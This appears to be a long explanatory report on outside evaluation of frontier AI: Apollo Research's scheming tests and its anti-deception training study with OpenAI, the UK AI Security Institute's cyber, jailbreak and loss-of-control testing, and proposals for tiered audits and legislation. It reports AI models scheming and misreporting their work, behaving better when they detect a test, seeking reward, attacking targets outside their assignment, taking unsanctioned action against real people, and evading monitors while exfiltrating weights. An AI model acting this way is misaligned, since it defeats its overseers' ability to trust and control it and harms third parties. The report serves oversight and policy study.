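Apollo's work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 comes close to the sequence it had in mind. Before the model's release in May 2025, Apollo tested an early version and found more strategic deception than in any leading model it had previously studied, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's page listing its assessments. It recommended against deploying that version. Apollo later compared the early version with the one Anthropic released. When testers gave the models no particular goal and no nudge, the released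 version schemed half as often, though still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When testers pushed the models strongly towards a goal, the two versions did not differ significantly. The comparison doesn't show how much Apollo's warning contributed to the improvement, and Apollo was still unsure whether its recommendation had been too cautious. It also admitted that its tests mixed capability with propensity and that the two were hard to separate.

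OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It could try again because staff could see the failures and still withdraw the model, whereas a competent schemer would try to hide its failures and prevent its withdrawal.

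### What the argument assumes, and where it could fail

Two of Apollo's eight assumptions concern the law. One is that regulation would have to require external, independent audits, because developers that choose their own auditors have an incentive to choose cheap ones. The other is that it would have to require specific action after particular bad results, without which, Apollo wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits". Critics of voluntary evaluation make a similar point. Apollo has mostly had to proceed without this legal backing. For example, thezvi observes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to let in embedded evaluators from Apollo and other organisations when it did so in November 2026.

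Others are technical. It must be possible to align advanced AI by studying current systems, finding their failures and improving on them. Developers must not train models to pass the audits. Researchers must also make progress in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because an evaluator who understood why a model behaved well could give much stronger assurances than one who had only observed its behavior. In 2023, Apollo was doing its own interpretability research. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes scheming, monitoring and governance teams, but no interpretability team.

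The remaining assumptions are practical. Audits must not be too slow or expensive, and if systems keep learning after release, auditors will have to keep re-examining them. The number of organisations able to build the most powerful systems must be small, since auditing everybody would be much harder. The system must also not escape before auditors examine it. The Hugging Face attack makes this last assumption seem less likely to hold.

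Apollo put false confidence first among the limits of audits. Evaluators might overstate how much assurance their tests provide, or a developer might use a favourable assessment to hide inadequate safety work. Apollo thought audits could do more harm than good in such cases, though it expected careful communication and better methods to keep the risk small. Developers might also neglect their own safety work because they expect auditors to catch problems, and after an accident they might cite the audit to avoid liability.

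A more basic weakness of behavioural tests is that they can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, because a different prompt or scenario might still elicit it. A positive result can also be misleading. In an early experiment on deception, Apollo gave a model a scratchpad for its reasoning, then wondered whether the scratchpad was leading the model to play a deceptive character. Apollo reran the experiment without the scratchpad and revised its interpretation.

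Apollo also expected developers to fit their models to the tests, deliberately or not. It proposed keeping some tests secret and using them rarely, because even a secret test influences which models developers keep if they rely on it often enough. It told NIST that red-teaming works only if developers do not know the testers' methods, and that friendships between testers and developers might cause leaks.

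Finally, auditors in 2023 might advise against deploying a model, but they could rarely tell its developer how to fix the problems they found. Apollo hoped this would change as it learned more about the causes of bad behaviour.

### The 2025 study with OpenAI

Two years later Apollo and OpenAI jointly tested a possible remedy, which OpenAI describes in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The researchers could not measure hidden goals directly, so they counted "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. A model might do this by claiming to have finished work it never did. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

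They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about it before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, require the model to report violations, and allow no exceptions for a higher purpose. If the model cannot comply, it should refuse and alert a human. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment. Punishing individual bad acts might only teach a model to avoid getting caught. The researchers hoped that a model that reasoned from principles would behave honestly in new situations.

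To check this, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these separately from the training environments, using different methods and covering different uses. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

Despite these large reductions, rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also ran an internal evaluation based on conversations representative of real use, with prompts that might lead a model to deceive the user. The training reduced deception there only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently in this evaluation, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and it did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

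The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which by itself can make a model behave better. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited this recognition out of the models' reasoning, and rarer when they inserted it. Some of the fall in covert actions might therefore not carry over to ordinary use. The whole analysis depended on reading and trusting the models' chains of thought.

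OpenAI concedes that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it. The study provides good evidence that the method suppresses covert actions across many unfamiliar tests, but only weak evidence about why. Apollo has since pursued that question, and its *Scheming research* page summarises a July 2026 paper which found that OpenAI-style production training, in which a model learns from rewards, increases "reward-seeking". This is a tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader will reward. Such a model could look steadily better in tests without becoming more honest.

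The study also shows how a specialist can help fix problems. OpenAI led most of the training and provided the infrastructure, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and also built training environments. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the two models' internal chains of thought during the project. Without Apollo, OpenAI might still have trained a model against deception, but with less outside help in checking whether the training had worked.

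This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Apollo's advice to NIST. Both teams had the training data and the test data, and OpenAI has since included the evaluations in pilot exercises with other developers. Sharing made sense in a research project meant to improve a method, but it makes the tests less useful for later audits. Apollo also had a stake in the remedy it was assessing. A developer that wants an independent verdict on a remedy would do better to ask an evaluator that had no part in it, or at least to have Apollo use tests that OpenAI has never seen.

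### From sponsored nonprofit to company

In its early years Apollo relied heavily on philanthropy. By the end of Apollo's first year, the UK institute had contracted it to develop evaluations for deception, according to Apollo Research, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's service for customising models before it launched. By December 2024 Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and beginning partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. It still lacked long-term donors and was seeking recurring commitments of at least a million a year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

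Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in 2026. It gave growing demand as a main reason, and said a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also expects AI safety to become a large market, which it intends to shape. The investor 50Y led its first funding round. The new company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors continue to fund the governance work and some of the research.

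To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission before other considerations. If the board grows to six seats, the sixth is reserved on the same terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, holds the third seat. The board has three seats, so the other two directors could presumably outvote him on an ordinary decision.

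Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software. A customer's security team sets firm limits on what the agents may do, and the customer's engineers configure the rest. One part of Watcher blocks or redirects unwanted actions as they happen, and another analyses past activity for failures. Apollo plans to use what it learns from customers to improve its monitors, and to publish findings that AI developers can apply to their own monitors.

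Selling a monitor gives Apollo a more direct way to reduce risk than the 2023 document described. Watcher can stop an agent from leaking a password without a regulator having to read a report first. In the terms of the causal framework, Apollo itself is limiting the agent's affordances. Watcher protects only companies that buy and use it, and for now it mostly deals with everyday failures. Apollo is betting that methods that work on today's coding agents will also work on more dangerous systems.

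### From testing models to studying how scheming arises

Apollo's ideas about evaluations have changed more gradually. In 2023 it mostly wanted auditors to look for dangers. A year later, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer could make a structured argument, or "safety case", that its system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Researchers from Apollo, METR, the UK institute, Redwood and elsewhere wrote the paper. In a safety case, the developer has to give positive reasons to think the system is safe, and an evaluator's failure to find a problem would be only part of the evidence.

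Apollo's conclusions about individual models show why this became more pressing. In August 2024 it judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, because the model reasoned poorly about itself and others when acting as an agent. In December 2025 it still judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research and outperformed the human baselines. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo reported only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the comparison models, which is reassuring only if there is already good reason to trust those older models.

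Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is on the same list, but Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of it. Apollo added its result for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's agents, some of which ran on that model, set up their main message board. Apollo's finding may still have been correct, since it concerned scheming by one model rather than cheating by hundreds of agents in a group.

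By May 2026 Apollo had made evaluations its "second priority" because, it argued, they cannot reveal what the next generation of models will do. Its first priority is now what it calls the science of scheming. It wants to know whether future models will develop misaligned preferences by default, and whether attempts to train those preferences away will fail. It suspects that training on longer tasks may encourage subtle deception and the pursuit of resources. Evaluations still supply the examples this research needs and help separate patterns common to many models from the quirks of a single model.

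The change of priorities also affects what Apollo wants to inspect. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* proposes that outsiders examine how a model developed, including intermediate versions, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. A record of training might show whether deception went away or became harder to see, which could help with the central weakness of the many-attempts argument. The case for these assessments depends on scheming being easier to detect during training than in the finished model. The post's author is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely, and thinks even a plausible chance would justify the assessments.

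Apollo has meanwhile put more effort into persuading governments. It planned to open an office in Washington in June 2026, and its chief executive testified to a Senate subcommittee on the same day as METR's president. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI, which began that November, draws on evidence from training and internal use as well as from tests.

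## The UK AI Security Institute: informing government and helping developers fix weaknesses

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, so its staff can take a worrying result straight to ministers, while METR and Apollo Research have to persuade governments from outside. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, explains that a government would want its own testers because it needs to understand AI better before it can make effective policy.

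When the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, the government's technology department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Within a year the team had more than 30 technical researchers, and it has since grown to more than 100. The institute may also get more money. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street press release from the end of November 2026, mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't give the institute's share.

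### Three routes to impact

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three "routes to impact": state awareness, international protocols, and work as an independent technical partner to AI companies. Each route relies on different people to act.

State awareness means telling policymakers what the institute has learned so that they can intervene in the right places. The main audiences are the rest of the British government, the US government and national security agencies. This can prevent a catastrophe only if the institute finds a dangerous capability early and explains it to non-specialists who can respond.

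Ministers would also find it easier to respond to a new test result if they had decided beforehand what would count as alarming. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote during its first year, set out a plan to trace the ways AI could lead to serious harm and identify "capability thresholds" along them. The institute would define in advance which test results put a model over a threshold, and crossing one should trigger particular precautions. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

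Through international protocols, the institute tries to get developers and other governments to adopt standards based on its findings. Ilott and Leung argued that no country could make AI safe alone, because people everywhere use systems built in a few places. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The institute also provides the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and by late 2024 it belonged to a network with nine counterparts abroad. This approach could reach developers that Britain cannot influence by itself, but it depends on governments agreeing and companies keeping their promises.

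As a technical partner, the institute tests a company's model, reports dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and suggests remedies. This is the quickest of the three ways to reduce risk because it doesn't require a minister or a treaty. The company only has to hand over the model and take the advice, though it is free to refuse.

These jobs can conflict. The institute may need to tell ministers or the public something that embarrasses a company, and then ask the same company for access to its next model.

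### What a government body can and cannot do

To judge whether a model would help a terrorist, an evaluator has to know what terrorists find difficult. A charity can consult published research and hire biologists, but a state body can also draw on secret intelligence about what particular groups have tried and where they failed. The AI Security Institute describes this access as the special advantage of state-backed evaluators, because detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about methods and attackers.

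The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which leads Britain's cyber defence, and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It works with the Home Office and law enforcement on crime. In 2024 its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

The institute's research agenda leaves out the details of its work on "dual-use science", which covers scientific abilities that people could use for good or harm. Ilott and Leung said the institute could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. This secrecy makes the work on some of the gravest dangers the hardest for outsiders to check.

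The institute also has the attention of ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In November 2026 its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were concerned that companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, which could lead to "recursive self-improvement", where each system designs a more capable successor without human involvement.

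The business magazine Inc. Russia summarises the directors' evidence. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day. The directors thought even partial automation was dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and any errors those systems miss could affect later models. The directors also admitted that they were speculating about the speed of progress, that shortages of computing power or data might slow it, and that many of their figures were the companies' own estimates.

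Burnham read out their main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham, who had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. METR's founder hopes her organisation's evidence will be useful when political interest in AI rises. The institute could give its evidence to a head of government while he was deciding what to do.

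But the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists recent ones with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and attributes some of the companies' trust in the institute to its success in hiring from leading developers. She adds that the institute cannot impose decisions on governments.

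### From "safety" to "security"

The founding document put both AI safety and AI security within the institute's scope. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on security, in which he included crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said that the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

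Critics did think the work would change. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's remit and might leave a range of harms unaddressed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* linked the change to the government's growing interest in using frontier AI for defence. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* attributed it to the government's wish to look friendlier to business.

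The critics were right that the government had narrowed the remit, but the change mattered less for catastrophic risk. The research agenda still covers AI systems that escape human control, manipulation, and the effects of AI on society, and the directors' letter to Burnham was chiefly about loss of control. With the new name, the government did signal to companies and allied governments that Britain would treat AI mainly as a matter of national security. That probably makes it easier for the institute to work with intelligence agencies and harder to speak for people whose complaint about AI is unfair treatment.

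### How the institute tests models

The institute refuses to certify models because it considers the science too young to assure anyone confidently that a system is safe. This means a company cannot honestly advertise the institute's approval, but also that ministers do not get a simple yes or no on whether a model is safe.

In its first year the institute tried out a scheme in which quick tests come first and surprising results trigger slower ones.

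| Tier | Methods | When the institute would use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | To look for possible concerns across many areas | 1 to 2 weeks, including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's abilities, new attack strategies, some expert testing | When light tests suggest a relevant increase in capability | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, possibly with studies of human users | After a large jump in capability or a worrying standard test | Several weeks |

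The elevated tier takes longer than the 10 to 14 days' notice that Dave Kasten says outside evaluators often get. With only that much notice, the institute might learn that a model needed closer study but have to do the study after release. The scheme also works only if the light tests rarely miss a danger, which the institute called an open scientific question.

The institute has released dozens of its evaluations for others to use, and in June 2026 it opened up more of the software behind them.

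### The Trends Report and the cyber tests

In December 2025, the institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report, its first public overview of the field. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report draws on two years of tests in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The government wanted to give officials, companies and researchers the same evidence.

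The institute's cyber work shows how quickly a trend in capabilities can change. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises a year's growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to about 5.3-fold. A department that planned its defences around the older figure would have prepared for much weaker attackers.

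The institute has more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, but these often underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from a model. It therefore has cyber experts work with the model directly, and it builds practice networks where an AI agent must carry out a whole attack. One of these simulated attacks has 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

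A single failure can ruin a long attack. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish three attempts in ten, and at about 98.4% to finish six. A small gain in reliability could therefore double the number of complete attacks, but ten attempts per version are too few to measure that gain precisely. If the two versions were equally good, and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, the newer one would do at least this well by chance about 18% of the time. The evidence that a model could complete the attack at all is stronger.

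In September the institute tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that, in simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. This result concerns the model's inclinations as well as its skill.

By December the institute had run into the same problem that METR has with its time horizons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The institute's staff wrote that it was "solved the first time we used it". GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help. Both models also carried out original security research on their own, which the institute had not seen before.

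The institute calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. But the simulated company had no human defenders, and the usual safeguards against helping with attacks were off. The test is therefore strong evidence of the models' skill, but much weaker evidence about whether the same attack would succeed against an alert security team.

### Better safeguards and alignment research

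Besides measuring what models can do, the institute works on protections that developers can adopt.

Its safeguards team looks for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get round a model's safety rules in general rather than for a single question. By the time of the Trends Report, it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) adds that protection varied between companies.

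Several hours of expert work may deter an impulsive criminal, but not a patient group with skilled members. If the first person to find a jailbreak publishes it, the delay disappears for everybody else. The improvement is still useful because it gives a developer more time to notice repeated attempts and block the account. The institute deserves some of the credit because it tells developers about weaknesses that they then repair, but the companies were improving their safeguards too.

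To reduce cyber misuse, the institute compiles examples of harmful and harmless requests to help developers decide what their models should refuse. It also studies ways to give defenders access to powerful models before attackers get them.

In its work on loss of control, the institute aims to ensure that AI systems either do not attempt catastrophic actions or cannot carry them out. Its researchers use fault tree analysis, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, to work backwards from a disaster to the failures that would have to happen together to cause it. For example, an AI system might escape with its own weights if it could both weaken the developer's security and avoid the monitors. The researchers then test for each ability separately to learn which protections a more capable model might defeat. One set of 50 tasks covers the skills a system would need to copy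 itself across the internet. In one task, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing legitimate work, without another AI model noticing.

The government also pays for outside research through the Alignment Project, which covers unintended autonomous behaviour and loss of control. If such research succeeds, it could make systems safer even if no regulator sees any test results, though developers would still have to adopt the resulting methods. The institute's directors told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

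### The American counterpart and the dispute over access

CAISI, the American counterpart, also tests models under agreements with developers. It has the advantage of belonging to the government of the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and model access. They ran several joint exercises that year. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, described the partnership to CEPA as "very robust".

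Events in 2026 showed how much Britain depends on access to American models. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American organisation allowed to assess it, and within a week it had published a warning about the model's hacking ability. But by September, the institute said in a letter, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

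On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption after the Trump administration blocked foreign testers, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about the new arrangement but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

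### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

British governments have changed position on this question. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published before the Seoul summit in May 2024, argued that voluntary testing was not providing assurance and that the institute needed statutory powers. The Labour government that took office that July planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed.

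Ministers' answer had changed by July 2025, when Feryal Clark was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The financial regulator, for instance, would oversee a bank's use of AI. This approach makes sense for many ordinary harms, but it does little about a model that becomes dangerous before anyone outside the developer uses it.

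The government softened its position in 2026. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of its approach, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. He also defended the voluntary system, arguing that the institute was already getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The September dispute weakened that argument. So did accidents that summer, including one in the institute's own tests, where agents with live internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

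In October Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. Some members of Parliament wanted to go much further. In September Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

The most detailed proposal came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This committee of MPs praised the institute but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Companies had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for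 an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that companies set different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Keeping the regulator separate may encourage developers to speak more openly to the institute, since it cannot punish them, but they might still hold back if they expect it to pass everything on to the regulator.

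Apollo argued in 2023 that audits are of little use unless the law also requires action on bad results, and the committee's regulator would at least have the power to act. But it would need grounds for prohibiting a release, and the institute says the science is not yet advanced enough to certify a model as safe. The regulator could instead prohibit releases when tests find particular dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, which requires less certainty than judging whether a model is safe overall. Parliament would also have to decide whether the rules cover only the underlying model or the whole agent, including its tools, passwords and internet access.

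Others worry about regulating too soon. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a frontier AI regulator, but notes that standards and scientific understanding of the risks are still immature. It mentions interim powers for ministers as one possibility. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would make Britain less competitive.

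Britain's limited reach is a harder problem for the committee's plan. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, which the committee describes as outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, made a similar suggestion in ITPro, that transparency be a condition of operating in the country. A company that valued the British market might comply, but one that did not could release its model elsewhere, and a hacker abroad could still use it against British targets. A sales condition also would not easily cover a model that a company uses only internally in California. If the White House told American companies not to share a model, a British law would make them choose between obeying their own government and selling in Britain.

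A law could still help in the more common case where a company has no instructions from the US government but finds testing inconvenient. It would also make access depend less on personal relationships.

When Burnham spoke on 30 November, he emphasised international agreement. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public benefits. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In its announcement, his office promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not mention the committee's proposed AI bill. The institute plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management,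 and these would also be voluntary.

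## Two objections to voluntary evaluation: require audits by law, or stop relying on evaluation

British MPs want a regulator because a company can refuse a voluntary test or ignore its result. Many people who work on AI safety share this worry but disagree about what to do. Some would keep outside assessment and make it more like a financial audit, with standards, deeper access and eventually a legal duty to take part. Others want a legal ban on building dangerous systems and think evaluation distracts from that goal.

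### The case for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for the first view. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. His 47 co-authors include METR's president and two people from Apollo Research, so this objection to present-day evaluation comes partly from evaluators, though not every author endorses every claim.

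According to the paper, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary customer. They assessed a model once, and the developer might change it soon afterwards. Private contracts set the terms of their work, and developers could influence its timing, scope and publication. Because taking part was voluntary, careless companies could avoid the burden of scrutiny that careful ones took on.

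Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to check a developer's safety claims against non-public evidence, and its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They want auditors to assess the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and still wrong about the danger the company poses. They call this mistake an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

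An auditor may examine the best-known product while a riskier research model runs inside the company with broader permissions. The audit becomes out of date if the company later gives the audited model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation becomes part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them.

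The attack on Hugging Face, six months after the paper appeared, fits the first description. An internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible, so an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could still have missed it.

To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look together at the models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing could point to an undisclosed training run.

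### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At higher levels, auditors see more, work over a longer period and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; chains of thought; a few internal documents | Tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
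| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Deeper access to key systems; safety documents; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to all models; detailed logs; authority to examine anything of concern | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
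| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits and several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains |

At AAL-1, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely on direct evidence and check that the model they tested is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-4, they no longer assume this. The idea comes from arms control, and according to the paper, governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

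They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. This group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best available at the time.

Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They considered AAL-1 already achievable when they wrote and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought the higher levels might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

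So audits at the levels the authors recommend for now would catch carelessness much better than dishonesty. That would still be an improvement, since a company can create serious risks without lying. But an AAL-2 audit could not rule out a secret training run, and audits at either level would give little assurance about a model that was good at scheming. In January 2026, the authors thought AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated attempts to undermine audits.

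Existing work is mostly at the lower end of the scale. The authors count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. The teams that METR and Apollo later placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some features of AAL-2, such as long stays and contact with staff. To reach AAL-2, the teams would also have to reproduce some of each company's own tests and compare its decisions with its written policies.

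Brundage and colleagues add two rules that would make an audit harder to misuse. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and lapse if they changed, so a company could not keep advertising a favourable report after replacing the model. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it.

The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of those who did it badly. Private auditors would do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire enough specialists.

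The authors are less definite about making audits compulsory. They doubt that pressure from customers and investors will get every developer audited, since some developers don't sell to businesses and others may gain by cutting corners. They describe a legal requirement as the more comprehensive approach, but formally recommend only that government agencies require audits before buying AI, especially for health and defence. They also accept that a broad mandate might burden developers without improving safety much.

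A mandate also needs a standard, and the paper does not settle what it should be. Existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies, with few rules about how safe the results must be. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes making developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, which would partly solve the problem. For example, a developer might assume that tests of today's model show what the next one will be able to do. An auditor could challenge that assumption even if nobody had yet agreed on an acceptable level of risk.

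### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than other American states. The main duties in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control.

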